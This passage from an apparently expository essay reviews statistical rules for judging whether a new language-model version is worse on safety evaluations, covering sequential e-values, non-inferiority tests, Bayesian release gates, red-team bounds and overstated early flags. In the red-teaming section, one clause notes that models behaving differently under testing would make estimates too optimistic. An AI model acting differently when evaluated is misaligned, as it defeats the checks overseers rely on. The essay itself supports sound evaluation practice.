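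That clean record is partly due to the setup. The target was accuracy on a fixed pool of questions, so labeling every question on which the versions might differ gives the exact difference in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues simulated the hardest case, with a change exactly equal to the tolerance, most runs ended with all of those questions labeled. A developer who uses a growing suite to learn about requests outside it never reaches the point where every relevant case is labeled.

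Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study the simpler task of measuring one model's accuracy on a benchmark with as few questions as possible. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions will be informative. No selection rule was best in all their synthetic tests, and choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive. SOLD's results on MMLU-Pro only partly conflict with this, because most of the saving in labels came from the judge's predictions rather than from the choice of prompts. Random selection needed 1.36 times as many labels as SOLD when it used the judge's predictions, and 5.4 times as many when it didn't.

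### Lower power at a fixed size

The main objection to e-values is that they waste data when the developer checks only once. This constructed table again assumes that 80% of discordant pairs go against the new version:

| Discordant pairs | Power, exact McNemar, single check | Power, e-value, check after every pair | False alarms so far, e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.5% |
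| 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 2.6% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 3.2% |

On a small suite with eight discordant pairs, the e-value test detects fewer than half as many regressions as McNemar's test. Balachandran's intervals are also very cautious. At a nominal error rate of 5%, they excluded the true difference in only one of 4,290 runs.

Defenders of the e-value test reply that it shouldn't be compared at a fixed size, because it can stop early or continue. In this example it needs about 17 discordant pairs on average to raise a flag, and sometimes only seven. A single McNemar test needs 18 to have more than 80% power, and if it misses the regression, the developer cannot simply add items and test again. The e-value test also removes the sawtooth in the power curve, because an earlier flag stands and adding pairs can never lower the probability that the developer has flagged the regression.

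This reply is convincing for a suite that will keep growing. A developer who will check only once should use a fixed-size test, and one with a few planned checks will usually get more power from a group-sequential design. Every sequential method needs a lot of data to detect small effects. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to about 18 percentage points, the betting test captured only 14 points on average.

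Bets lost on early items also make later regressions harder to detect. If the first ten discordant pairs split evenly, the wealth falls to 0.11, and the new version must then fail on 12 discordant pairs in a row to raise a flag. That matters if the developer later extends the suite to an area where the new version is worse. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in monitoring deployed systems by starting a new bet at every time step and adding up the wealth from all the bets. Such monitors have a weaker guarantee, because they control the average time until a false alarm rather than the probability that one ever occurs.

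### Dependence on the bet

The factors 1.6 and 0.4 correspond to staking 60% of the wealth on each pair. Any stake from 0% to 100% gives a valid test if the developer chooses it before seeing the result, but the choice can greatly affect the test's power. A flag requires 17 pairs in a row against the new version at a 20% stake, but only five at a 100% stake, the same number as in the fixed-size test. At 100%, however, a single pair against the old version permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

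If the stake is too large, the test can fail to flag a real regression no matter how many pairs are added. When 60% of discordant pairs go against the new version and the stake is 60%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.085 per pair on average, so the wealth shrinks toward zero and the test will probably never raise a flag. The same happens at this stake for any regression in which fewer than about 66% of discordant pairs go against the new version. The best stake for a 60% split is 20%, and even then the test needs about 150 discordant pairs to raise a flag.

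This seems to require the developer to guess the size of the regression in advance, but there is a way around it. The developer can divide the starting unit among many imaginary bettors with different stakes and add up their wealth. The total is still fair when there is no regression, so Ville's inequality still applies. With λ for the stake and equal weight on every value from 0 to 1, the combined wealth is

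$$W=\int_0^1(1+\lambda)^b(1-\lambda)^c\,d\lambda.$$

The mixture reaches 18.1 after six straight failures and 255/8, or 31.9, after seven, so it also needs seven. With enough data, it detects any constant regression, however slight. SOLD uses a similar average. For a growing suite, the mixture is a better default than a single stake unless the developer has a particular regression in mind.

Methods that choose which items people label face a subtler version of the problem. To keep their estimates unbiased, they give more weight to labels from rarely selected items. The usual rule for minimizing variance rarely selects an item when the judge is almost certain about it, so a surprising label on that item would have an enormous weight. The test must therefore keep every stake small in case such a label appears. Zhou and colleagues found that this rule needed up to 14.3 times as many labels as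 SOLD on MMLU-Pro, and Hsu and Shekhar found the same weakness when their method gave some questions a very low probability of selection. Poor selection increases the number of labels needed but does not cause extra false alarms. When Balachandran deliberately reversed the judge's advice, the intervals still contained the true difference in all 48 runs.

### The order of the items

For a fixed stake, the order of the results doesn't affect the final wealth, but it does affect the highest wealth along the way. Suppose seven pairs count against the new version and two against the old. If the seven come first, the wealth reaches 26.8 and raises a flag before falling to 4.3. If the two come first, the wealth drops to 0.16 and then climbs to 4.3, well below the threshold of 20. A developer who tries different orders until one raises a flag has no protection against false alarms. When a batch of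 results arrives together, the developer should either update the wealth once, after the whole batch, or process the items in a random order drawn beforehand.

The order in which items are added also matters if the difference between the versions varies by topic. Suppose the new version is worse on cybersecurity prompts and better on privacy prompts, with no change in its overall failure rate. If the developer adds all the cybersecurity items first, and 80% of their discordant pairs go against the new version, the test will flag a regression within 22 pairs with probability 0.79. That flag is correct for cybersecurity but wrong for the suite as a whole. This does not contradict Ville's inequality, which requires π to be at most one half for every pair, given the earlier results. Equal overall failure rates do not ensure that when the items are added in topic blocks.

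Drawing items at random from the full range of topics solves this if the range is known in advance. Zhou and colleagues draw their prompts at random from a fixed pool. A developer who expects to add new topics can instead run a separate test for each, dividing the allowed error among them, and then every flag refers to a particular topic. (Items written in response to earlier results cause further trouble.)

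If the mix of requests changes over time, there may be no single difference to test. Balachandran measured how often the intervals missed the running average difference when the mix shifted. With an allowed rate of 5%, they missed it in 6.4% of runs under gradual change and in 15.9% under sudden bursts. Restarting the intervals every 2,000 inputs, so that each covered only its own period, lowered the rates to 0.01% and 6.5% of those periods. However, restarting means the developer can no longer combine evidence across periods.

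## Estimating the change against a tolerance

The tests so far check whether the new version is worse than the old one by any amount, but a release decision depends on how much worse it is. Supporters of estimation would therefore ask the developer to report the estimated rise with its uncertainty and compare both with a tolerance, the largest rise the developer will accept. On this view, losing the flag at the 16th item hardly matters, because the estimated rise was 27 points with 15 items per version and 25 points with 16, and both are far too large.

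### Why "not significant" does not mean "no worse"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, calls the new model "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor on all categories of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. OpenAI tested for significance with an exact McNemar test and did not flag extremism, where the share of acceptable responses fell from 100% to 94.3%.

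The extremism scores in that table are all multiples of 1/53, so the set probably held 53 conversations, of which the new model failed three and the old one none. With three discordant pairs, the two-sided p-value is at least 0.25. If the old model failed none, the new model would have had to fail at least six conversations, or 11%, for the test to flag a regression at the 0.05 level. The exact 95% upper limit on the new model's failure rate is about 14%. The results are consistent with both no change and a serious regression.

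OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the reverse case. Before release, OpenAI had the new model answer a large sample of past ChatGPT conversations again and compared its violations with those of GPT-5.5, using a two-sided Fisher test at a significance level of 0.1. The rate of disallowed sexual content rose significantly, from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI accepted the rise because the absolute rate was low and the model met its "safety bar" in this area. This decision relied on a tolerance, but OpenAI gave no figure for the bar, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was set beforehand.

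(The 5.7-point drop and the 0.02-point rise are not directly comparable, because the first set consists of deliberately difficult conversations and the second of ordinary traffic.)

### Non-inferiority tests

Medical researchers have a standard method for showing that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, called a non-inferiority test. It reverses the burden of proof. With Δ for the true rise in the failure rate and m for the tolerance, the hypotheses are

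$$H_0:\ \Delta\ge m\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \Delta<m.$$

The null hypothesis is now that the new version is "unacceptably worse", the wording *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) uses for comparisons of predictive models. Rejecting it at the 0.05 level is the same as finding that a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for the change Δ is below the tolerance m. If the suite is too small, the limit is high and the new version fails the check.

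Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this with two looser rules. Restated for failure rates, with d for the estimated rise, σ for its standard error and z = 1.645, a developer could release the new version if

- the estimate is within the tolerance: d ≤ m
- no excessive harm is detected: d − zσ ≤ m
- non-inferiority is shown: d + zσ ≤ m

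In their example, the true rise is 20 points, the tolerance is five and the standard error is ten. A developer would release this bad version 56% of the time under the "no detected harm" rule, and less than 0.1% of the time under the non-inferiority rule. If a smaller suite doubled the standard error to 20 points, the developer would release it 81% of the time under the "no detected harm" rule, so testing less would make release easier.

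Zhang and colleagues apply the rules to slices, which are parts of an evaluation fixed in advance, such as languages or types of harm. The developer keeps the old version unless the new one passes a non-inferiority test on every slice. Having 32 slices does not require making each test stricter, because a new version that is beyond the tolerance on some slice can be released only if it passes the test on that slice. The probability of this is at most 5%, however many other slices there are.

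They simulated a candidate that was just beyond the tolerance on one slice (a drop of 0.022 in the average score, with 0.02 allowed) and better than the old version on all the others, with 512 examples per slice. These are the percentages of trials in which each rule released it:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate within tolerance | 41.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| No detected harm | 92.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
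| Exact non-inferiority | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The "no detected harm" rule gets worse with more slices because it corrects for the number of tests. The correction protects against false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test to block a release.

The non-inferiority rule limits the chance of a harmful release only when a single candidate is tested. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the significance level by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. A developer who tests several checkpoints of a model on the same suite and ships whichever passes needs the same correction.

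### The number of items needed

The main objection to non-inferiority tests is that good versions fail them too. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and tried to certify updates with a tolerance of three points per digit. No update was certified in any of the five runs, or in any of the five runs of a second experiment where continued training had improved average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and used a very conservative bound. With 36 examples, that bound allows for a change of 41 points even if the two networks score identically. Certifying a three-point tolerance with it would require about 6,700 examples per digit.

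Better tests need fewer items, but no test can rule out a large rise in the failure rate when the suite is small. If both versions pass all 15 items in a suite, no valid test at the 0.05 level can rule out a rise of 18 percentage points, because a version that fails 18% of the time has just over a 5% chance of passing all 15.

For larger suites with shared items, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a planning formula. It uses the probability π_D that the two versions disagree on an item:

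$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\pi_D}{m^2}.$$

This is the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided non-inferiority test at the 0.05 level if the versions are equally good. Singh uses it for equivalence tests, which must rule out a change in either direction, so the chance of passing is only about 60%.

Singh studied models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. In 1,707 comparisons with the original models, the median disagreement rate was 12%. At that rate, a two-point tolerance requires 1,855 items, and a one-point tolerance requires four times as many. A two-point tolerance also requires four times as many if the new version really is one point worse. Disagreement can be high even when total scores nearly match. Two compressed versions of one model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 math problems, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of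 them, so a two-point tolerance would have required 2,730 problems.

Few developers do this calculation. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a numerical tolerance set in advance.

### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance chosen after seeing the results proves nothing, since the developer can always pick a number just above the upper limit. Even a tolerance fixed in advance can be chosen for the wrong reason. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two accuracy points because a paired comparison on its 2,000 items could not resolve anything smaller, and it advises users whose errors are more serious to choose a smaller margin. The paper states this reason openly, but for a safety check the developer should first decide how much additional harm is acceptable and then build a suite large enough to detect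 it.

It also matters whether the tolerance is absolute or relative. In the GPT-5.6 case, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would permit the rise in sexual content, but a tolerance of a 25% relative increase would not. For rare failures, an absolute tolerance can allow harm to double or triple. A relative tolerance is stricter but requires far more data.

Tolerances also add up over successive releases. If each version's failure rate may be two percentage points higher than the last, ten releases can add 20 points without any breaking the rule. *TAME* (2026) reports experiments on AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, in which comparing each version with its predecessor protected every category of performance only when the tolerance was zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference version, or setting a limit on the total decline. The fixed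 reference is simpler, but the developer has to keep an old model running and retest it whenever the suite grows.

### Intervals from small evaluations

An estimate is only as useful as its error bars. Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the usual approach for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question and taking the standard error of those differences:

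$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_N^2+SE_O^2-2\,SE_N\,SE_O\,r},$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In a worked example, Miller finds that an evaluation needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5, which would halve the variance, but mistakenly reduces it by only a third. With the stated correlation, the answer is about 727. The advice that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable.

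These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are approximately normal, so they can be badly wrong on small suites. If the new version fails 4 of its 15 items and the old version fails none of its 15, the unpaired formula gives a 27-point rise in the failure rate, plus or minus 22 points. All of that uncertainty comes from the new version, because the formula gives the old version a standard error of zero, even though 15 passes don't prove that it never fails.

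Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracy rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The standard 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. For a single model, Bayesian intervals and the Wilson score interval, which uses a better approximation, contained it close to 95% of the time at every size. For the difference between two models on shared questions, every non-Bayesian method they tried contained the true difference less than 95% of the time on small samples.

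The simulation favored the Bayesian intervals because it drew the true rates from the uniform distribution those intervals assume. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by clustering the true rates around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals for a single model were then too wide on small samples, but generally still no less reliable than the standard ones. The most extreme fixed rate they tried was 95%, so it is unclear how well the intervals do on a safety suite where each version fails 1% of items.

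### The Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates are plausible before testing, and updates it with the results. The simplest choice is a uniform prior for each version, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and the two versions as unrelated. After four failures against none on n items each, the rates have the distributions

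$$\theta_N\sim\mathrm{Beta}(5,\,n-3),\qquad \theta_O\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,\,n+1),$$

and the probability that the new version is worse works out as

$$P(\theta_N>\theta_O)=1-\binom{n+1}{5}\bigg/\binom{2n+2}{5}.$$

The subtracted fraction is Fisher's p-value for five failures against none on n + 1 items each. In general, using uniform priors has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure to the new version and one imaginary pass to the old one, then running Fisher's test.

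Added passes therefore weaken the Bayesian result too. The probability that the new version is worse falls from 0.9783 at 15 items per version to 0.9778 at 16, and approaches 31/32, or 0.969, with further passes. But the 16th item doesn't change a verdict, because there is no verdict unless the developer sets a cut-off.

The same distributions also give the probability that the rise exceeds a tolerance, here set at five percentage points in a constructed example:

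| Items per version | Estimated rise (points) | Probability that the new version is worse | Probability that the rise exceeds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27 | 97.8% | 95% |
| 16 | 25 | 97.8% | 94% |
| 50 | 8 | 97.2% | 72% |
| 100 | 4 | 97.0% | 29% |

The best argument for estimation on a growing suite is that it uses the items both versions pass as evidence that the difference is small. The last column reflects that evidence, but a p-value for "any difference" does not.

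Critics of Bayesian methods object that the answer depends on the prior, and here it depends heavily. Bowyer and colleagues cite Patricia Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test is itself equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors. Those priors start from the assumption that the new version never fails and the old one always does. Under these priors, the probability that the new version is worse falls from 95.02% at 15 items to 94.94% at 16.

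Uniform priors are also hard to believe for two versions of one model. They make the two failure rates independent, so the probability of a rise of more than five percentage points is 45% before any testing. Suppose instead that 90% of updates leave the failure rate unchanged and 10% make it worse, with all pairs of rates in which the new version is worse equally plausible. Given the same four failures against none, the probability that the new version is worse is then only 35% with 15 items and 33% with 16. A developer with a record of past releases should use it to build the prior, and should report how much the conclusion changes under other reasonable priors.

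### A Bayesian release gate

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this type that an Italian consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate calculates the probability that the pass rate has fallen by more than three points. It blocks the new version if this probability is at least 80%, sends it to human review if the probability is lower but at least 40% (50% in a more lenient setting), and otherwise promotes it.

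They simulated candidates whose true pass rate had fallen by five points from a starting rate of 80–90%, depending on the type of question. They used 20 to 200 items per version and ran 1,000 repetitions at each size. The stricter gate still promoted 22% to 35% of these regressed candidates. A naive gate, which promotes whenever the observed drop is at most three points, promoted 29% to 42%. The lenient setting promoted 30% to 44%, which at some sizes is no better than the naive gate.

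Part of the reason is that the test is hard. The true drop is only two points beyond the tolerance, and even with 200 items per version the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points. But the burden of proof matters more. This gate promotes a candidate unless there is at least a 40% probability of an excessive drop, whereas a non-inferiority test at the 0.05 level in effect requires that probability to be at most about 5%. The last row of this table is a normal approximation for such a test in the same simulation with 200 items:

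| Gate | Promotes after a 5-point drop | Promotes when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 29% | 82% |
| AGO, stricter setting | 22% | 76% |
| Non-inferiority, 0.05 level | 1% | 22% |

The non-inferiority test would stop nearly all the bad candidates, but also more than three quarters of the harmless ones. To promote 80% of unchanged versions, it would need about 1,600 items per version. It would need fewer if the analysis accounted for the versions sharing items, which AGO's does not. Zeloni and colleagues defend their gate as a way to send doubtful cases to people. It is reasonable for that purpose, but it cannot support a claim that promoted versions are no worse.

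### When no one observes a failure

If neither version fails any item, Fisher's p-value is 1 on a suite of any size, and McNemar's test has no discordant pairs. Estimation still gives an upper limit on each version's failure rate. For n independent items, the exact 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this to work out what a clean result is worth. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) Zero harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, give an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. To weigh that as evidence, Kaur compares an elevated harm rate of 0.1% with an acceptable rate of 0.05%. The likelihood ratio is

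$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520}\approx0.77.$$

A clean result is thus 77% as probable from the more harmful model as from the safer one. Someone who thought the two models equally likely beforehand should lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to 44%. A single harmful response would be 1.54 times as probable from the more harmful model and would raise that probability from 50% to 61%.

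For more common harms the picture is much better. If the rates in question are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result has a ratio of 0.07. These are the numbers of prompts, all without harm, that Kaur calculates for different claims:

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of this rate, against half of it, fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

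Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than bounding one model's rate. Detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability requires about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer worried about rare harms may therefore do better to set a limit on the new version's failure rate. This also limits the increase, since the old version's rate cannot be below zero.

Besides adding prompts, evaluators can use a skilled attack, which Kaur points out carries more evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 for unsafe versus safe. A passive set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match that if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. Measuring the campaign's success rates is difficult because it requires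 reference models known to be unsafe, and models that behave differently under testing would make the estimates too optimistic. The calculations also assume that prompts are independent and resemble real use. Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

### Cut-offs and their costs

A release decision needs a cut-off, and with a cut-off, a Bayesian verdict can also change as the evaluation set grows. For example, a developer might flag a regression when the probability that the new version is worse is at least 97.5%. If the new version fails four items and the old version fails none, the regression is no longer flagged once the set reaches 24 items per version. With Altham's extreme priors and a cut-off of 95%, this happens at 16 items per version, the same number as under Fisher's test.

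Non-inferiority verdicts can also flip as the evaluation set grows. In a constructed example with a tolerance of five points, the developer certifies the new version once the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is below 5%. A version with no failures reaches that point at 59 items. If it then fails the 60th item, it loses the certificate and cannot regain it before the 93rd, even if it passes every other item. Checking after each item also requires the sequential methods described earlier, several of which can work with a tolerance.

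Estimation lets developers derive the cut-off from the losses that each kind of mistake would cause. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the odds of unacceptable risk are at most 1/L, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If L is 100, the developer should hold back any version with more than about a 1% probability of being unacceptable. Blocking a release only when that probability exceeds 97.5% implies that an unnecessary delay is 39 times as bad as releasing an unsafe model, which few developers would defend. With a cut-off based on losses, one evaluation item can still change the verdict, but only when releasing and waiting have almost the same expected loss.

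## One growing suite judged by each rule

In this constructed example, a developer runs the old and new versions on the same 50 items, then extends the suite to 100 items and later to 200. No item defeats both versions. These are the running totals and the results of each method:

| Items | Failed only by new / only by old | Fisher p | Exact McNemar p | E-value | Rise in failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
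| 50 | 6 / 0 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 16.8 | 12 ± 9 |
| 100 | 7 / 2 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 4.3 | 5 ± 6 |
| 200 | 13 / 3 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 28.8 | 5 ± 4 |

The p-values are one-sided. The e-value uses the earlier betting factors of 1.6 and 0.4, and the developer updates it only at these three sizes. The last column shows an approximate 95% interval. At the 0.05 level, both fixed-size tests flag a regression at 50 items and at 200, but not at 100. The e-value reaches its threshold of 20 only at 200 items.

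### One calculation of each kind

Fisher's p-value at 50 items is the probability that all six failures fall on the new version by chance:

$$\binom{50}{6}\bigg/\binom{100}{6}=0.013.$$

McNemar's p-value at 100 items is the probability of at least seven heads in nine tosses of a fair coin:

$$\frac{36+9+1}{512}=0.090.$$

The e-value at 200 items is

$$1.6^{13}\times0.4^{3}=28.8.$$

The estimated rise at 50 items is 6/50, or 12 points, and its margin is

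$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12-0.12^2}{50}}=0.09.$$

This first interval, from 3 to 21 points, is rough because it applies a normal approximation to six failures, all on one side. Newcombe's method allows an asymmetric interval and gives 2 to 24 points. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses this method on sets of about 20 items.

A normal approximation can also change a verdict. At 100 items, its test statistic is the difference of five failures divided by the square root of the nine discordant pairs, or 1.67. That is just above the one-sided cutoff of 1.645, so an approximate test would have kept the flag. But if the versions were equally safe, the new one would do worse in at least seven of the nine pairs 9% of the time. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.008, 0.055 and 0.006, so it flags at the same sizes as the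 exact test.

McNemar's test is the right one when the versions are tested on the same items. It agrees closely with Fisher's here only because the versions never fail the same item. The difference is larger on ordinary benchmarks. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that, for a typical compressed model, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

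### Why the flag disappears and returns

In the second batch of 50 items, the new version alone failed one item and the old version alone failed two. That brought the total to seven of nine discordant pairs against the new version, one fewer than McNemar's test requires for significance. Had the second batch contained no disagreements, the p-value would have stayed at 0.016. In the third batch, of 100 items, the new version alone failed six and the old version alone failed one. The total was then 13 of 16, one more than the test requires.

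Luck alone can explain the reversal. If the first nine discordant pairs had come in random order, the two against the old version would both have been among the last three with probability 1/12. That is somewhat unusual, but nine pairs are too few to show that the second batch tests something different.

The e-value starts just short of its threshold, because reaching it takes seven straight failures and the first batch has only six. The second batch cuts the e-value by about three quarters, and the third multiplies it by 6.7. The verdict depends on how often the developer updates the e-value and what stake they use, both of which they have to choose beforehand. If the developer had updated after every item, and the new version's one failure in the second batch had come before the old version's two, the e-value would have reached 26.8 and raised a flag in that batch. The mixture that averages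 over all stakes gives 18.1, 2.7 and 13.7 after the three batches, so it never flags this version.

### How the first flag overstates the rise

At the first flag, the estimated rise was 12 points. On the 150 items added afterwards, which were not used in that flag, the estimated rise was (7 − 3)/150, or 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about four points.

Some of this shrinkage was predictable. On 50 items, the smallest result that McNemar's test can flag is five items that only the new version fails and none that only the old version fails, an estimated rise of 10 points. If the true rise is five points, every flagged estimate at this size is at least twice the true value. Suppose the true rates are 6.5% for items that only the new version fails and 1.5% for items that only the old version fails. The test then flags a rise at 50 items only 12% of the time, and the estimated rise in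 those cases averages 11.7 points.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that it is worst when power is low, and warns that lowering the significance level may aggravate it. The e-value has the same weakness, since at 50 items it needs at least seven failures against none, a difference of 14 points. Controlling false alarms across repeated checks does not correct the estimate. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out that even a several-fold exaggeration does not count as an error in the standard theory of testing, which concerns only whether there is an effect.

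Medical trials that stop early for benefit have the same problem. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and selected those that crossed the stopping threshold at an interim check. The median observed reduction in risk was 55%, when the true reduction was 39%. Overestimates were 8.5 times as common as underestimates, and raising the threshold from two standard errors to three hardly helped. The number of events mattered most. Keeping the typical overestimate below five percentage points of relative risk required about 250 events, and the constructed suite has only 16 failures even at 200 items. The direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size, as fewer than 1% of the stopped trials had tested a harmful treatment.

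Repeated runs can also show that a difference was exaggerated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054, largely because of a 0.3 lead on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task was zero.

A developer can avoid the bias by reporting the rise at a size planned in advance, whatever the earlier results were. Five points is a fair estimate if the developer always planned to go to 200 items. If the developer would have stopped at the first flag, the 12-point estimate is biased upward, and the later items give a better one.

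### The error costs of each rule

To compare the rules, suppose the three checks come after 6, 9 and 16 discordant pairs, as they did here. In a real regression, 80% of discordant pairs go against the new version. The error rates are then:

| Rule | Flags a harmless version | Misses the regression |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar at each check, any flag counts | 5.4% | 19% |
| McNemar at the last check only, level 0.05 | 3.8% | 20% |
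| McNemar at the last check only, level 0.11 | 10.5% | 8% |
| E-value at each check, threshold 20 | 1.2% | 40% |

The second row also applies to a developer who tests at every stage but uses only the latest result, provided the final size was fixed beforehand. Testing three times and counting a flag at any stage raises the false-alarm rate only slightly above 5%, because the exact test is conservative at these counts.

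If one new version in ten has a regression of this kind, the e-value rule has the lowest expected loss only when a missed regression is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Between that ratio and five, the single test at 0.05 has the lowest expected loss, and above five the single test at 0.11 does. Counting any flag doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any ratio. So a developer who fears missed regressions does better to loosen the level of one planned test than to act on every early flag. The e-value rule does poorly here because its advantage is that it doesn't need a fixed schedule, and this comparison has one.

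With these assumptions, the e-value again gives the probability of a regression: 65% at 50 items, 32% at 100 and 76% at 200. When the flag disappears at 100 items, a regression is still about three times as probable as it was before testing. Holding the version back at that point is right if a missed regression is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

Technology companies have reached similar conclusions about A/B tests, which try a change on some users. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) derives the threshold from a loss function. Using eBay data, it concludes that 0.05 may be too strict in some settings, though that threshold may be popular because it crudely protects against testing variants repeatedly. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) finds that if changes are as likely to help as to hurt, a company maximizes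 its returns by adopting any change with a one-sided p-value below 0.5. The equivalent in a release check is to keep whichever version looks safer, which here is the old one at all three sizes. That rule gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size, which few people would accept for safety.

### What evidence could settle the disagreements

At 100 items, a defender of fixed-size tests would say that 0.090 correctly describes the evidence in those items. A defender of sequential tests would reply that the developer had already taken one chance to raise a false alarm at 50. The developer can't use data to decide whether a release check is meant to describe the current evidence or to limit false alarms across repeated looks, but can learn how much the choice matters by checking how often past suites grew and who acted on the intermediate results. The developer can also run the whole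 procedure on comparisons where nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues did this with optimizations that provably preserve a model's behavior, and their test did not flag them.

Rerunning an unchanged model produces plenty of discordant pairs for such a check. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items in one run and eight in the next, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. Evidence from large effects is less useful for judging a five-point regression. ZayxShawn's betting test found the one real improvement at every level from 0.01 to 0.10 without accepting a false one, but that improvement was about 57 points of accuracy.

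Replaying past releases on enlarged suites would show how often each rule misses regressions and raises false alarms. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, did something similar with 123 past A/B tests at Netflix. They warn against judging a rule on the same data used to make its decisions, because the winner's curse makes bad rules look good. Replaying more experiments doesn't remove this bias. They instead split each experiment, applied the rule to one part and measured the result on the other. A rule chosen this way raised the estimated return by 33%, and Netflix adopted it. A developer could likewise apply each rule to the original items and score its decisions on items added later.

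Because regressions are rare, it is hard to choose a significance level by replaying past releases. A hundred releases with ten true regressions would produce about two misses at the 0.05 level and one at 0.11, which is too few to choose between the levels. Even a perfect replay would not show how bad a missed regression is, so judging severity also requires incident records and judgment.

The third disagreement is about whether any rise matters or only one above a tolerance. With a tolerance of ten points, the developer could release the version that every test in the first table flags, because the upper limit on the rise at 200 items is 8.2 points (one-sided, 95%). Both results are correct, because the failure rate has probably risen and the rise is probably below ten points. But the new version failed more than four times as many items as the old one, so a ten-point tolerance would be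 generous.

This choice affects how to build the suite. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, since these add cost without helping a test detect whether there is any degradation. With only the 16 discordant items, the McNemar p-value would still be 0.011, but the estimated rise would be 62.5 points instead of five. A developer who tolerates a rise up to a set size therefore needs the other 184 items, or at least their number.

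Developers' reports often address only whether there was any rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a worse score for hateful images as a regression that "is not statistically significant". OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 lean toward catching changes because the company did not correct the tests for the number of categories.

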